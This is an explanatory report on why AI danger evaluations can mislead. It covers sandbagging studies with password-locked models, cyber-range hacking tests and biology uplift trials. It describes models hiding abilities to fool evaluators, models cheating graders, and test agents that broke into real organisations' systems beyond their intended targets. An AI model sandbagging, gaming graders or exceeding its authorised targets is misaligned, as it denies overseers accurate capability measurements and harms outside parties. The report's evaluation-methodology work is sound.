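A released model may be protected by classifiers, which are separate programs that read its inputs and outputs and block prohibited requests, and by safety training, which changes the model itself. Evaluators usually switch off some of these protections. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) describes running without the released models' cyber safeguards as standard for hacking tests, and Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) explains that reducing them makes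 capability measurements more accurate.

Switching off a model's classifiers leaves its safety training in place. Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) describes hacking tests in which the models ran without the usual classifiers and monitoring but were not the "helpful-only" versions that Anthropic sometimes uses. In one run, a model concluded that it was attacking a real company and stopped. Anthropic wants its models to do this, but a model without safety training might have carried on. If a model stops because it mistakes a simulated target for a real one, the score will understate what an attacker could get from a version that doesn't stop.

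Evaluators can find open refusals by reading the transcripts, but a model that appears to try and gives a worse answer than it could is much harder to spot. Training a model not to refuse may even produce this behaviour, because the training may remove only the explicit refusals. *Auditing Games for Sandbagging* (Taylor, Black et al., 2025) lists this as one way a developer could accidentally create a model that sandbags, or conceals its abilities. The paper also mentions models that underperform as a strategy and people who deliberately train a model to fool evaluators.

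### Hidden abilities and access to fine-tuning

To test which elicitation methods uncover hidden abilities, researchers deliberately hide abilities in models. A password-locked model performs at its full ability when the prompt contains a password and underperforms when it doesn't. Because the researchers know the password, they can measure the full ability and how much of it a method recovers without the password. If a model scores 80% with the password and 30% without it, a method that raises the locked model's score to 70% has recovered four-fifths of what was hidden.

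*The Elicitation Game* (ICML 2025) compared several elicitation methods on ordinary password-locked models and on a new kind made more resistant by a technique called circuit-breaking. *Eliciting sandbagged LLM capability via structural interventions on attention-head functional networks* (2026) explains that this technique trains the model's internal representations, as well as its answers, to differ when the password is absent.

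The results depended on the task. On multiple-choice questions about weapons of mass destruction, prompting methods such as showing the model worked examples and writing the beginning of its answer recovered the ability of both kinds of model. Activation steering, which alters a model's internal signals while it runs, did not work. On programming tasks, where the model must produce a whole solution, only fine-tuning recovered the abilities of the circuit-broken models. Combining methods generally helped, but *The Elicitation Game* recommends fine-tuning wherever evaluators can do it.

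*Stress-Testing Capability Elicitation With Password-Locked Models* (2024), which introduced this way of testing elicitation, had already shown that fine-tuning on a few good demonstrations was often enough to unlock a model. This held even when the demonstrations all came from a narrow part of the subject. Reinforcement learning, in which the evaluator only scores the model's answers, also worked in many cases but was less reliable.

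Taylor and colleagues made the problem harder by turning it into a contest. A red team trained five models, some of which underperformed on certain tests, and a blue team had to identify them. The blue team first had 160 person-hours to read transcripts, try prompts and examine the models' internal activity, but could not train the models. It classified one of the five models correctly, flagging all three harmless models and missing one of the two sandbaggers. The red team hid underperformance best by training a model to copy a weaker model's answers, which made its mistakes look natural.

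The blue team then had another 80 hours and permission to fine-tune. Training on a single correct answer from the relevant test restored the full performance of every sandbagging model. The team still classified only two of the five models correctly, because the same training sometimes improved the harmless models as well. Fine-tuning is therefore an unreliable way to detect sandbagging, but this matters less to someone who only wants to know what a model can do, because if one example raises a harmless model's score, the original test had probably understated that model too.

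The demonstrations had to come from the test on which the models were underperforming. Training the models on tasks where they were already doing their best did not restore their performance elsewhere, and neither did training them not to refuse. This is a serious limitation when testing for dangerous capabilities. Taylor and colleagues could take their demonstrations from Claude Opus 4.1, a much stronger model than the Llama model they were testing. An evaluator testing the strongest model in existence has no stronger model to supply demonstrations, and human experts may be unable or unwilling to write out a correct solution to a weapons problem.

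These experiments show that a model can score low despite high ability, and that careful prompting can fail to reveal that ability. They do not show that any released model sandbags, or how often it happens. Password-locked models also may not accurately represent models that underperform for reasons of their own. Taylor and colleagues think the locked models may be easier to unlock, because a model with a goal could adapt and resist. But a model that plans to underperform might reveal the plan in its written reasoning, whereas a password-locked model can underperform without planning. Both sandbagging models in their study came from the same base model, and all the tests had clear right answers.

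Outside evaluators often can't fine-tune the models they test, while anyone who downloads or steals the weights can. Fine-tuning can also restore abilities that a developer tried to keep out of a model from the start. In October 2026 AISI reported that removing hazardous material from the training data of open-weight protein models was effective, but that the effect did not necessarily survive fine-tuning. Testing such a model as released could accurately measure what most users can do with it and still greatly underestimate what a biologist with some data and a little computing power could do.

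### Short testing windows

An evaluator with a few days can try only a few prompts and scaffolds, and may not have time to fix the faults they find in the transcripts. An attacker can keep working for as long as the model is available.

The sandbagging contest shows how much evaluators may have to leave out when time is short. Its time limits were meant to resemble those of a real testing exercise. The blue team had been allowed to prepare its methods beforehand, but it still didn't try several techniques until after the contest, including fuzzing, which disturbs a model to see whether its performance changes. Some of these techniques looked promising, but by then the researchers knew which models were sandbagging, so Taylor and colleagues don't claim that more time would have changed the outcome.

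More time may not help evaluators who lack the necessary access. The blue team improved elicitation more in 80 hours with fine-tuning than in 160 hours without it. Extra time is probably most useful when evaluators already have the tools they need and can spend it finding faults and trying again.

### Realism against containment

A real attacker can look up documentation, download software and read about newly discovered flaws. A model without internet access has to rely on what it learned in training and whatever the evaluator has put in the sandbox. AISI therefore used to give models internet access in its hacking tests. Its *Incident Report*, from August 2026, says AISI tested models under "deliberately permissive conditions", with the open internet available and some safety filters off.

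The report disclosed that agents had acted against real people and organisations in 10 of 122 runs of one hacking exercise, across several models. Nine of the 43 runs with Claude Mythos 5 involved such actions, according to Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026). Anthropic had just disclosed that models in its own tests had gained access to real organisations' systems. It had found three cases in about 141,000 test runs, and later a fourth. Anthropic had told the models that they were offline, but an error had left the internet connection open.

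In several of these runs, the model had trouble reaching the simulated target it was supposed to attack, then found a real organisation with the same name and broke into its systems. These runs probably counted as failures on the exercise, even though the model had succeeded against a real target. The methods were basic, so the break-ins reflect weak defences as much as the model's ability. Still, the two organisations that Anthropic had managed to reach by the end of July had not noticed anything.

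The testers responded by reducing realism. *Building a more secure environment for evaluating dangerous capabilities* (2026) reports that AISI paused its riskiest hacking tests and had resumed most testing by the start of October. AISI now controls internet access more tightly and monitors runs as they happen, and it has reassessed the design of the tests. Anthropic asks outside testers of its unreleased models to keep hacking tests offline by default. It agrees to exceptions only after considering whether the testers can reliably stop a run that goes out of bounds. It also suspended live internet access for all its internal evaluations after finding further unintended actions on real websites, which it describes in *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (2026). OpenAI's *Securing our frontier model training environment* describes a similar move to offline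 environments.

The effect on scores should differ between the two organisations. Most of Anthropic's hacking tests were already offline, so closing an accidental connection changes little. AISI, however, removed an internet connection that it had included to make the test realistic. If a model tested in November 2026 scores lower than one tested in July, the missing connection could be the reason. If the scores are equal, the newer model may be better. AISI could separate these effects by rerunning the older model under the new rules.

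An offline test probably understates capability more on some tasks than on others. The gap should be small for a puzzle that contains everything needed to solve it. It could be large when an attack depends on a flaw that became public after the model's training ended, or on specialised software that the sandbox lacks. Evaluators can copy manuals and software libraries into the sandbox, but they have to guess in advance what the model will need. Removing internet access also prevents a model from looking up the answer to a published exercise, so an offline score can be lower but more accurate.

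Some of the other new precautions could also lower scores. Anthropic asks testers to state in every prompt which targets and actions are allowed, and to end any run that breaks the rules. Real attackers set no such limits, and a cautious model may avoid an unusual but permitted route. However, Anthropic also asks testers to confirm beforehand that each exercise has a solution. Its reason is that models facing an impossible task tend to look for a way around it. The check also prevents a broken exercise from counting as a lack of ability.

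Anthropic has called for a wider discussion of how to weigh the realism of internet access against its risks. The case for containment is strong, because a test with internet access could cause the kind of harm it is meant to prevent. But a developer that uses an offline result to show that a model can't do something should disclose that the test was offline and explain why internet access would not have changed the outcome. A reasonable compromise would be to test offline first and allow limited, monitored access only for tasks where it could change the result enough to affect a decision.

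Security concerns can also prevent a test altogether. In September 2026, *OpenAI and Anthropic could withhold new AI models* (Kelly, 2026) covered reports that AISI would not get access to the two companies' new models. AISI has since published results for GPT-6.2 Astra, so OpenAI did not shut it out completely. *Developing a framework for secure third-party access to frontier AI* (Hurel, Glantz and Cuthbert, 2026) had recommended in April, before the incidents came to light, that security concerns not impede safety-critical evaluation.

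### Outdated models in published research

Governments and journalists also learn about AI from academic papers, which often test models that are no longer the best available. *Frontier Lag* (Gringras and Salahshoor, 2026) measured how far behind these papers are. It identified 18,574 papers published between January 2022 and April 2026 that evaluated language models in fields such as medicine, law and education. It compared the models in each paper with the best one publicly available at the time of testing.

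The comparison used the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many benchmarks into one scale on which GPT-5 scores 150. Across the 12,668 papers that could be scored, the median gap was 10.45 points, about 1.3 times the distance between Claude 3.7 Sonnet and Claude Opus 4.5. The gap was growing by about 4 points a year.

The headline figure relies heavily on estimated dates, because only 18.4% of the papers with full text available gave the date of their tests. For the 746 papers that stated a date and tested a model on the index, the median gap was 3.52 points, about a third of the headline figure. If Gringras and Salahshoor's estimated dates for the other papers are too late, they compared those papers with models released after the tests, which would inflate the gap. The gap may also be smaller in the dated papers because authors who report their dates are more careful in general and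 choose newer models. The smaller figure is probably the safer estimate of how far behind authors are when they run their tests, though it comes from only 6% of the scored papers. Readers face a larger gap than either figure suggests, since new models keep appearing after the tests.

Apart from the models' age, another problem is that some papers tested a cheaper model when the same company offered a stronger one released at about the same time. Many also left out the settings. Among papers on reasoning models, only 21.2% of the full texts stated whether reasoning was switched on. Yet about half of all abstracts drew conclusions about "AI" in general. A reader could easily take "a small model without tools failed at this task in 2024" to mean that AI can't do it.

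Several small handicaps can combine into a large one. Gringras and Salahshoor suppose that each handicap leaves a fraction of a model's capability and that these fractions multiply, so nine handicaps that each leave 90% would together leave 0.9⁹, or about 39%. They warn that real handicaps interact and can partly compensate for each other, so the true loss could be smaller. The calculation also shows why removing a single handicap may not reveal much of what a model can do.

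Gringras and Salahshoor did not repeat any of the studies with newer models, so they can't tell how many conclusions would change. Some tasks may also be too hard for the best models. For misuse, the tested models need to be compared with those attackers can get, including open ones that anyone can download and modify. In mid-2026 AISI found that two recent open models performed about as well on hacking tasks as the best closed models released four to seven months earlier. A paper that tests a year-old model on hacking may therefore describe a weaker model than attackers can download for free.

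## How favourable test conditions overstate danger

Test conditions can also be easier than those an attacker would face. In a typical hacking exercise, the evaluator tells the model exactly what to achieve, makes sure a solution exists, and has a program mark the answer within seconds. No security team is watching, so a noisy command or a wrong guess wastes only a few tokens. Sometimes the model has seen the answers in training or exploits a flaw in the grader, and sometimes the evaluator has tuned the scaffold on the test tasks themselves. Each of these can raise the score without improving the model's capability in the wild.

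### Exact instructions and a guaranteed solution

METR describes the tasks behind its time horizons as self-contained and well specified, with clear success criteria that a program can check. Clear specifications make scores easier to interpret, because when a model fails a vague task, an evaluator can't easily tell whether it lacked the skill or misunderstood the request. But turning a vague aim into well-specified tasks is a large part of real work. Someone who wants to extort money from a company has to work out which of its systems matter most and whether it keeps backups. A high score on well-specified tasks is weak evidence that a model could work out such things for itself.

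The effect of a guaranteed solution is easier to estimate. Suppose a model finds the flaw in 80% of programs that contain one, and each search costs $50. If every program in the test contains a flaw, each success costs $62.50. If only one real program in ten contains such a flaw, the model succeeds in 8% of its searches and each success costs $625. The test overstates the success rate tenfold, although $625 is still within reach of a poorly funded attacker. The calculation also leaves out that a real attacker has to decide when to give up, while a model that knows a flaw exists can keep looking.

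### Leaked answers and exploited graders

Epoch AI, a research group, points out that SWE-bench Verified mostly tests whether models can fix simple bugs in twelve well-known Python projects, and that models may have been trained on some of the answers. Models may also have been trained on solutions to published hacking exercises, since people often post them online. A model that has memorised a solution will score well on the exercise but may do much worse on a network nobody has written about.

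Models also sometimes pass by exploiting the grader. When METR tested GPT-5 before its release, it had an AI system review the model's written reasoning, which detected many cases of cheating, according to METR's *Progress Report June-August 2025* (2025). It is hard to correct a score for this. If a model passes 60 tasks out of 100 and cheats on 12 of those 60, it has solved 48 honestly. But it might have solved some of the other 12 honestly if the shortcut hadn't been there, so its real success rate on these tasks is between 48% and 60%.

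Some grading faults make a model look less capable than it is. OpenAI notes that coding benchmark tests can be too strict, because programmers wrote them to check one specific change and they may reject a different solution that works equally well.

### Picking the best of several scaffolds

An evaluator looking for a model's ceiling will usually try several scaffolds and report the highest score. Suppose five scaffolds are equally good, each with a true success rate of 50%, and the evaluator tries each one on 50 tasks. Luck alone will spread the five scores, with a standard deviation of

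**√(0.5 × 0.5 / 50) ≈ 0.071, or about 7 percentage points**

Suppose an evaluator tests a system on 50 tasks with each of five scaffolds, and its true success rate is 50% with every scaffold. Each score then has a standard deviation of about 7 percentage points. If the errors are independent, the highest of the five scores will on average be 1.16 standard deviations above the true rate, so the evaluator will report about 58%. If the evaluator runs the winning scaffold again on 50 new tasks, its expected score is 50%.

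With 20 equally good scaffolds, the expected best score rises to about 63%. With five scaffolds and 500 tasks, it falls below 53%. The bias is also smaller when luck affects only some of the tasks. If every scaffold always solves a quarter of the 50 tasks, always fails another quarter, and depends on chance for the remaining half, the expected best score is about 56%.

Tuning a scaffold on the test tasks inflates scores more persistently than luck does. A lucky score tends to disappear when the evaluator repeats the same tasks, but a scaffold adjusted until it passes those tasks will keep passing them. Only new tasks reveal the error, which is one reason METR adjusts its scaffolds on a separate development set.

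Claude 3.5 Sonnet scored 29 points higher on SWE-bench Verified with the best public scaffold than with a simple one. Luck can explain only a small part of this gap, because on 500 tasks, picking the highest-scoring of even 50 equally good scaffolds would add about 5 points.

### Code that passes the tests but that maintainers would reject

SWE-bench's grader runs a set of tests on the model's code. In a real project, a maintainer responsible for the software also reads a proposed change and decides whether to merge it into the official version. METR (2026) measured the gap between these two standards. Four active maintainers from three of the benchmark's twelve projects reviewed 296 AI-written changes, without knowing whether a person or a model had written each one. The changes covered 95 issues and came from five models, the newest of which was Claude Sonnet 4.5.

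Maintainers' decisions are partly subjective, so METR also gave them 47 human-written changes that the projects had already accepted. They would have merged only 68% of these. METR therefore divided the models' merge rates by 0.68 to allow for this inconsistency. For example, if a model's code passes the tests on 60% of issues and maintainers would merge it on 25%, the adjusted merge rate is 37%, which is 23 points below the pass rate.

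On average, the adjusted merge rate was 24 points below the test score. Without the adjustment, the gap was 35 points. Even after the adjustment, maintainers would have turned down roughly half of the changes that passed the tests. A looser standard, which counted any change more than 80% of the way to being acceptable, also gave scores about half as high as the tests did.

Some of the rejected changes were badly written or ignored the project's conventions. Others had passed the tests without fixing the issue, or had broken other parts of the program. The tests seem to have rarely rejected valid fixes. Maintainers reviewed a small sample of changes that had failed the tests, covering 27 issues, and found only one issue where the failed change was a valid fix.

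METR does not see the gap as a limit on what the models could do. The models had a single attempt, whereas a human developer would normally get comments and revise, and METR expects that better prompting could fix many of the problems. The study also covers only three projects and one scaffold, and all five models are now well behind the best. METR found some evidence that merge rates were rising 9.6 points a year more slowly than test scores. But when it counted only models that had been the best available at their release, the difference fell to 4.1 points, with a standard error of 12.1.

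For misuse, the reasons for rejection matter more than the size of the gap. An attacker doesn't care whether malicious software follows a project's style guide, so rejections for poor style are weak evidence about danger. Code that passes a test but doesn't work would be useless to an attacker too. But someone trying to slip a hidden flaw into a widely used open-source program has to satisfy its maintainers, so the stricter standard is realistic for that attack.

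### Work that needs judgement

In November 2026, Kinniment and colleagues at METR reported that public models reached time horizons of up to 27 hours on METR's new, harder tasks with checkable answers, and that the horizon was doubling about every 3.6 months. On coding and optimisation, the models usually matched or beat the skilled people METR had tested. They were weaker on research tasks that required judgement, such as designing AI evaluations, but they were also improving on hard-to-score tasks, so the gap may not last.

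One explanation, which Newsroom America takes from *MIT Technology Review*, is that reinforcement learning has driven much of the progress in coding and mathematics, where a program can check the answer. The method is harder to use when success is ill-defined or slow to confirm, as in choosing a new research direction. If this is right, automatic scoring distorts a test in two ways. It gives the model quick feedback during the test, and it restricts the test to the kind of task on which developers have trained models most.

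Data from inside AI companies fit this pattern. OpenAI reported that in October 2026 its agents completed, unaided, an estimated 46% of their assigned research tasks that would take a person two to four hours. On METR's tasks, agents succeed about 50% of the time on much longer work. The commentator Ramez Naam (2026) calculates in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* that, at 80% success, the time horizon estimated from METR's trend is 33 times OpenAI's internal one and 41 times Google's.

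Those ratios are rough. Naam estimated METR's horizons from the models' scores on another index, and real company tasks may depend on knowledge the agent never received. The horizons are also uncertain. *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026), a reanalysis of METR's data, found that they would change by a factor of 2.3 in either direction if METR's human completion times were wrong by as much as people typically differ from one another. The doubling time changed by less than 10% in every version of the analysis. An error of a factor of 2.3 could not by itself explain a ratio of 33, so much of the difference probably comes from the tasks.

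A long time horizon is better evidence of a model's ability in hacking, where it often gets immediate feedback on whether something worked, than of its ability to run a research programme or a propaganda campaign. For those activities, the measured horizon could be far too high.

### Ten steps and one alarm

A real attack usually needs many steps to succeed in sequence. If an attack has ten necessary steps and the model has an independent 90% chance of succeeding at each, it has about a 35% chance (0.9¹⁰) of completing the attack. An evaluator who tested the steps separately and reported the average success rate of 90% would greatly overstate the danger.

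But suppose the model can safely retry each step once. It now fails a step only if both tries fail, which happens 1% of the time, so the probability of completing all ten steps is 0.99¹⁰, or about 90%. The model's skill at each step is the same in both cases, so the difference comes entirely from the chance to retry after a mistake.

Let d be the probability that a failed try ends the attack, either because a defender notices or because the mistake can't be undone. With one retry when the attack survives, the chance of passing a step is

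**0.9 + 0.1 × (1 − d) × 0.9**

| Chance that a failed try ends the attack (d) | Success at each step | Success over ten steps |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 99% | 90% |
| 50% | 94.5% | 57% |
| 100% | 90% | 35% |

Some mistakes end an attack even if no defender notices them. The model might crash the server that holds the data it wants, or lock the only account it can use by guessing too many passwords. Successful steps can also raise an alarm. In a ten-step attack, if failed tries carry no risk but each completed step carries a 5% chance that a defender detects and stops the attack, the success rate falls from 90% to 54%.

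A test without defenders removes all these risks unless some mistakes in it are irreversible. A large token budget also lets the model retry many times. The score then mostly measures whether the model can eventually complete each step, which is only part of what an attacker needs.

### Simulated company networks

The UK AI Security Institute built its cyber ranges, which are simulated company networks, because simpler exercises had become inadequate. Ghanem's talk *Cyber Range Design at UK AISI* (2025) says that capture-the-flag exercises lack realism, have limited complexity and represent defensive monitoring poorly. The institute's own ranges were to include several operating systems, realistic network layouts and defensive tools. Older tests have also become too easy. The security company Armadin's agents beat every public hacking benchmark within four weeks, according to *AI's hacking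 skills are outgrowing the tests* (Constantin, 2026).

The best-known range, The Last Ones, is a chain of 32 steps across four subnets, which are separate parts of a network. The model has to move through them to reach a final objective. McFadyen and colleagues gave partial credit for each of 32 milestones, but during a run the model received feedback only on whether it had completed the whole task. It therefore had less help than a simpler exercise would give.

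The range also favours the attacker in other ways. AISI calls the simulated company small and weakly defended. According to the trade publication TechInformed, the range was deliberately vulnerable, and the American and British evaluators who tested Kimi K3 on it gave the model initial access to the network. Kimi completed the attack in one of ten attempts, compared with six of ten for Mythos Preview. One success in ten is compatible with a true rate anywhere from under 1% to about 45%. But Moonshot AI, Kimi's developer, has since released the model's weights, so attackers can make as many attempts as they can afford.

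Even a small chance of detection could greatly reduce such success rates. Suppose a defender had a 3% chance of discovering and stopping a 32-step attack at each step. The attack would go undetected 38% of the time (0.97³²), and a model that succeeds in 60% of its attempts without a defender would succeed in about 23%.

Zero Energy, the institute's hardest range so far, removes some of these advantages by having stronger security controls and no planted route. AISI consulted Britain's National Cyber Security Centre when developing its harder ranges. GPT-6.2 Astra still completed Zero Energy in all 12 runs. GPT-6 Astra completed 11 before an unrelated infrastructure problem stopped the twelfth, according to EconoTimes' *OpenAI’s GPT-6.2 Astra Completes All 12 Tests* (2026). GPT-6.2 Astra's 12 successes imply, with 95% confidence, a true success rate of at least 78% on that range under those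 conditions.

The conditions were still favourable in important ways. Thesis9's *Can GPT-6.2 Astra Hack a Network on Its Own?* (2026) points out that no security team was watching the network and that a set-up error gave GPT-6.2 Astra a head start. The model's quickest run took 5 hours 18 minutes, and it might have taken longer from the intended starting point. The head start seems unlikely to explain the whole result, given how completely GPT-5.6 Sol failed on the same range, but a fair comparison would need runs without the error.

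Despite these limits, the National Cyber Security Centre said that organisations must reassess their resilience now, according to Constantin's *GPT-6.2 Astra ‘blew through’ the UK’s hardest cyber test in five hours* (2026). That seems the right response, because stronger controls alone did not stop the model in the test. This makes it more important for organisations to have people or systems that notice an intrusion and react.

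### Tests of evasion and active defence

Avoiding detection appears to be a separate skill from breaking in. Irregular's *Assessing GPT-6 Astra* compares that model with GPT-5.6 Sol on several kinds of short challenge:

| Type of challenge | GPT-5.6 Sol | GPT-6 Astra |
|---|---|---|
| Network attack simulation | 94% | 100% |
| Finding and exploiting vulnerabilities | 85% | 100% |
| Evasion | 51% | 52% |

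The newer model solved every challenge in two categories but hardly improved at evasion. Testing it on a range without defenders would show the improvement but not the remaining weakness. The 52% is an average over Irregular's challenges, so it isn't the probability that a whole attack would go unnoticed. Irregular concluded that offensive use of the model could pose a meaningful risk to real systems, but that the model could not successfully attack fully hardened targets.

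A few tests now include a defender that acts during the attack. In experiments by Alias Robotics, a security company that sells such defences, an AI defender closed ports and changed network rules as AI attackers worked. The company's *The Unfair Advantage in Cyber Defense* reports that the attackers' success rate fell to between 0% and 55%, and that the defender stopped every attack in several military-grade set-ups. However, a more technical description of what looks like the same work gives 0% to 55% as the size of the reduction. If attackers succeeded 80% of the time without a defender, a fall *to* at most 55% would mean that the defender always helped substantially, but a fall *by* 0% to 55% would mean that in some set-ups it made no difference.

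Either way, the effect depended strongly on the network, so evaluators can't correct a score from an undefended test by subtracting a fixed amount. An automated defender that responds within seconds could also make a test harder than many real attacks. A small company may have nobody watching its network at night, so evaluators should estimate the risk to it from a test with an inattentive defender or none.

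### Attackers also choose favourable conditions

Defenders of favourable tests can reply that criminals look for weak networks, try again when an attack fails, and build tools for the kind of system they want to break into. A test that seems too easy compared with the average case may therefore represent the worst real case accurately.

In the ten-step example, an attack that ends at the first mistake succeeds only 35% of the time. But an attacker who tries to rob five similar companies has an 88% chance of succeeding against at least one, if the attempts are independent. Each attempt takes few resources, and being caught by one company matters little if the others don't hear about it in time and the police can't identify the attacker.

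Real systems can also contain attack paths like those that evaluators plant in test ranges. The AI Security Institute used a frontier model to find one in its own cloud platform, for under £150 in tokens. The path took five steps and let an ordinary user reach other users' work and data. The institute's engineers could follow it once they saw it, but thought a routine review would probably have missed it. Organisations do not always notice intruders either, as Anthropic found when it contacted two that its models had broken into by accident.

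The reply works less well when the attacker has a particular target. A group that wants to shut down one well-defended power station can't move on to a weaker one after raising an alarm, and the defenders may fix the weakness the group used. The reply also fails where each attempt uses up something hard to replace, such as a rare material or an employee's trust. For such attacks, a score from an undefended range could be much too high even for a skilled and patient attacker.

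Some favourable test conditions resemble real attacks more closely than others. Giving the model access to the network puts it in the position of a criminal who has bought a stolen password. A specialised attacker would build a scaffold tuned to one type of software, and an attacker with five scaffolds can try them all on the same target without knowing which is best. Even memorised answers can help against a company that hasn't fixed a well-known flaw. But an attacker gains nothing from a grader that accepts faked work, or from an 8-point gain due to chance in a comparison of scaffolds, so evaluators should remove those errors whichever attacker they have in mind.

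## Evidence from people and from real use

A test of a model working alone leaves out the person who would misuse it. That person may already be able to do the work, or may be unable to follow the model's advice. Experiments in which people attempt tasks with and without AI include the person, as do reports of real misuse.

### Uplift as a difference between groups

To measure uplift, or what a model adds to the resources people already have, researchers assign volunteers at random to two groups, give only one group the model, and compare the results:

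**uplift = success rate with the model − success rate without it**

Random assignment makes the groups similar on average in skill and motivation, so if their results differ by more than luck would explain, access to the model probably caused the difference.

Uplift can differ greatly from the model's own score. Suppose a model answers 90% of questions correctly in each of three subjects. In the first, people with a search engine score 85%, and the model raises this to 90%. In the second, it raises their score from 10% to 70%. In the third, they again start at 10% but distrust many of the model's correct answers and reach only 20%. The uplift is therefore 5, 60 and 10 points, respectively.

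*Evaluating Human-AI Safety* (Vaccaro, Song and colleagues, 2026) recommends at least three conditions: people with ordinary tools such as web search, the AI alone, and people with the AI. The AI-alone condition shows whether people add anything to the model's work or merely pass it on. The paper expresses uplift as a ratio, U, the performance of people with AI divided by that of people without it.

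Ratios are easy to compare across tasks, but they can hide how much danger a model adds. U is 5 whether a model raises the success rate from 1% to 5% or from 15% to 75%, but among 1,000 people who try, the first increase adds 40 successes and the second adds 600. If people succeed only with the model, U is infinite. Vaccaro and colleagues treat this as a warning that the model has made something newly possible, though in a small trial an infinite U could also be due to chance.

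Most of the earlier trials listed by Vaccaro and colleagues had people write plans or answer questions related to biological or chemical weapons. The reported uplift ratios range from 0.94 to 2.5. For Claude 3.7 Sonnet, the ratios were 1.5 and 1.32 in two Anthropic trials that used different tasks, and 2.1 in a trial reported in the model's own documentation. So uplift depends on test conditions too. These ratios compare scores, and a plan that scores twice as high isn't necessarily twice as likely to work.

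Researchers disagree about which statistical mistake to guard against. Vaccaro and colleagues think missing a real danger is worse than a false alarm, so they want trials to have a 95% chance of detecting the smallest effect that matters for safety, for example U = 5. *Principles and Guidelines for Randomized Controlled Trials in AI Evaluation* (2026) instead recommends a significance level of 0.005 for new causal claims, ten times stricter than the usual 0.05. With the same number of participants, a trial that uses the stricter level is more likely to miss a real effect. That may be reasonable for a claim that AI helps students learn, but it seems to guard against the wrong mistake when a missed effect could lead a developer to release a dangerous model.

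### Novices in a laboratory

*Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) reports the largest public trial of hands-on biology. Its 153 participants had very little laboratory experience. Over eight weeks in the summer of 2025, they could attend 39 four-hour sessions in a fully equipped laboratory. They worked on five tasks that together model part of the work of producing a virus, using materials chosen to be safe. They received goals but no instructions.

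All 153 participants could use the internet. The 77 people in the AI group could also use the latest models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI, with the safety classifiers switched off. The researchers blocked AI tools for the other 76. The staff who assessed the results did not know which group each sample came from.

The main outcome was completing all three core tasks. Four people in the AI group did so (5.2%), compared with five in the internet group (6.6%). The ratio of the two rates is 0.79, with a 95% confidence interval from 0.24 to 2.62, so the result is compatible with AI cutting the success rate by three-quarters or multiplying it by 2.6. It is evidence against a fivefold increase, which would have given the AI group a success rate of about 33%.

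The trial was too small to detect a moderate effect because the tasks were much harder than expected. Hong and colleagues had planned for success rates of about 19% without AI and 40% with it. At the rates they saw, a trial would need roughly 350 people per group for a 90% chance of detecting a doubling.

The secondary outcomes suggest some benefit from AI. The AI group had a higher success rate on four of the five tasks, although none of the differences was statistically significant. The clearest difference was in growing cells, where 68.8% of the AI group succeeded against 55.3% of the internet group (p = 0.059), and the AI group succeeded about six days sooner. Among the 128 people who attended at least 35 sessions, the rates were 79.7% and 62.5% (p = 0.025). That comparison excludes everyone who dropped out, so it does not compare the full randomised groups, and the researchers did not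 correct for testing several outcomes.

Hong and colleagues also pooled the five tasks in an analysis they added afterwards, which estimated that AI multiplies the success rate on a typical task of this kind by 1.42 (95% interval 0.74 to 2.62). They also divided four of the tasks into 22 smaller steps. For 21 of these, the share of participants who reached the step was higher in the AI group. Mid-2025 models therefore probably helped novices get started and make progress, but the trial can't show whether they helped many more people finish.

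### Novices at a computer

*LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks* (Zhang, Knight and colleagues, 2026) found a much larger effect with models from about the same period. Participants worked at a computer, answering biology questions or writing programs, and had up to 13 hours for the longest tasks.

| | Hong and colleagues | Zhang and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Work | Hands-on laboratory tasks | Questions and programming |
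| Participants | 153 | 57 |
| Result without AI | 6.6% completed the core tasks | About 5% accuracy |
| Result with AI | 5.2% completed the core tasks | Just over 17% accuracy |
| Ratio (95% interval) | 0.79 (0.24 to 2.62) | 4.16 (2.63 to 6.87) |

Zhang and colleagues describe the AI group as 4.16 times more accurate, but that figure is an odds ratio. It compares the odds of a correct answer (the chance of being right divided by the chance of being wrong) with and without AI. Accuracy itself rose about 3.4-fold. Ten people without scientific backgrounds did the written and multiple-choice tasks, and they alternated between working with and without AI rather than being randomly assigned to one condition. The estimate therefore depends heavily on a few people, though an effect this large is unlikely to be due to chance alone.

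With AI, the novices outscored experts on three of the four tests that had expert results. On one set of virology questions, the novices scored 27.7% with AI and 5.1% without it, while experts scored 22.2%. The experts had no AI and only 15 to 30 minutes per question, so the comparison may overstate the novices' advantage.

The type of task probably explains much of the gap between the trials. On a written test, the model's answer can be the finished product, and a participant who copies it gets the mark. In a laboratory, the answer is only one step towards success:

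**chance of success = chance of having a workable plan × chance of carrying it out**

Suppose AI raises novices' chance of producing a workable plan from 20% to 60%. A written test would show an uplift of 40 percentage points. If novices can carry out only one workable plan in ten, their success rate rises from 2% to 6%. In a trial with 75 people per group, the expected number of successes would be 1.5 without AI and 4.5 with it. The difference would probably not be statistically significant, even though AI had tripled the success rate.

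AI may also add little to planning when people can already find good instructions. On the only benchmark where Zhang and colleagues found no uplift, participants received the key scientific paper for the task. Those without AI averaged 58%, and those with it averaged 53%. This is weak evidence because some models refused to help with the task and the researchers accidentally left out part of the instructions.

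Written advice is also a poor way to teach manual skills. Both laboratory groups rated YouTube as their most helpful resource, above any single model, perhaps because a video can show how to handle equipment. Novices may also fail to recognise wrong answers. On one laboratory task, the models often gave incorrect details, and the AI group requested materials sooner than the internet group but chose the right ones about as often. An error that would lose one answer on a written test can set laboratory work back by days.

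Batalis (2026) notes in *What Did We Actually Measure?* that when a model is tested alone, its ability to find errors that researchers have added to a published laboratory protocol isn't direct evidence that it can help someone work out why their own experiment failed. *Artificial intelligence and biosecurity* (2026) advises against directly comparing uplift estimates from different kinds of study. It recommends measuring the stages of the work separately, including finding information, planning, physical execution and recovering from failure.

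### Written plans and their comparison groups

Trials in which people write complete attack plans cover more of what a misuser would have to do, but nobody can carry out the plans to see whether they work. *A Threshold Exceedance Framework for CBRN Uplift Evaluation in Frontier Language Models* (Gupta, Mohanty and colleagues, 2026) reports one of the largest such studies, with 527 participants. People with limited training wrote plans involving chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons, using either a search engine or an unreleased model. Experts then graded the plans without knowing whether the writer had used the model.

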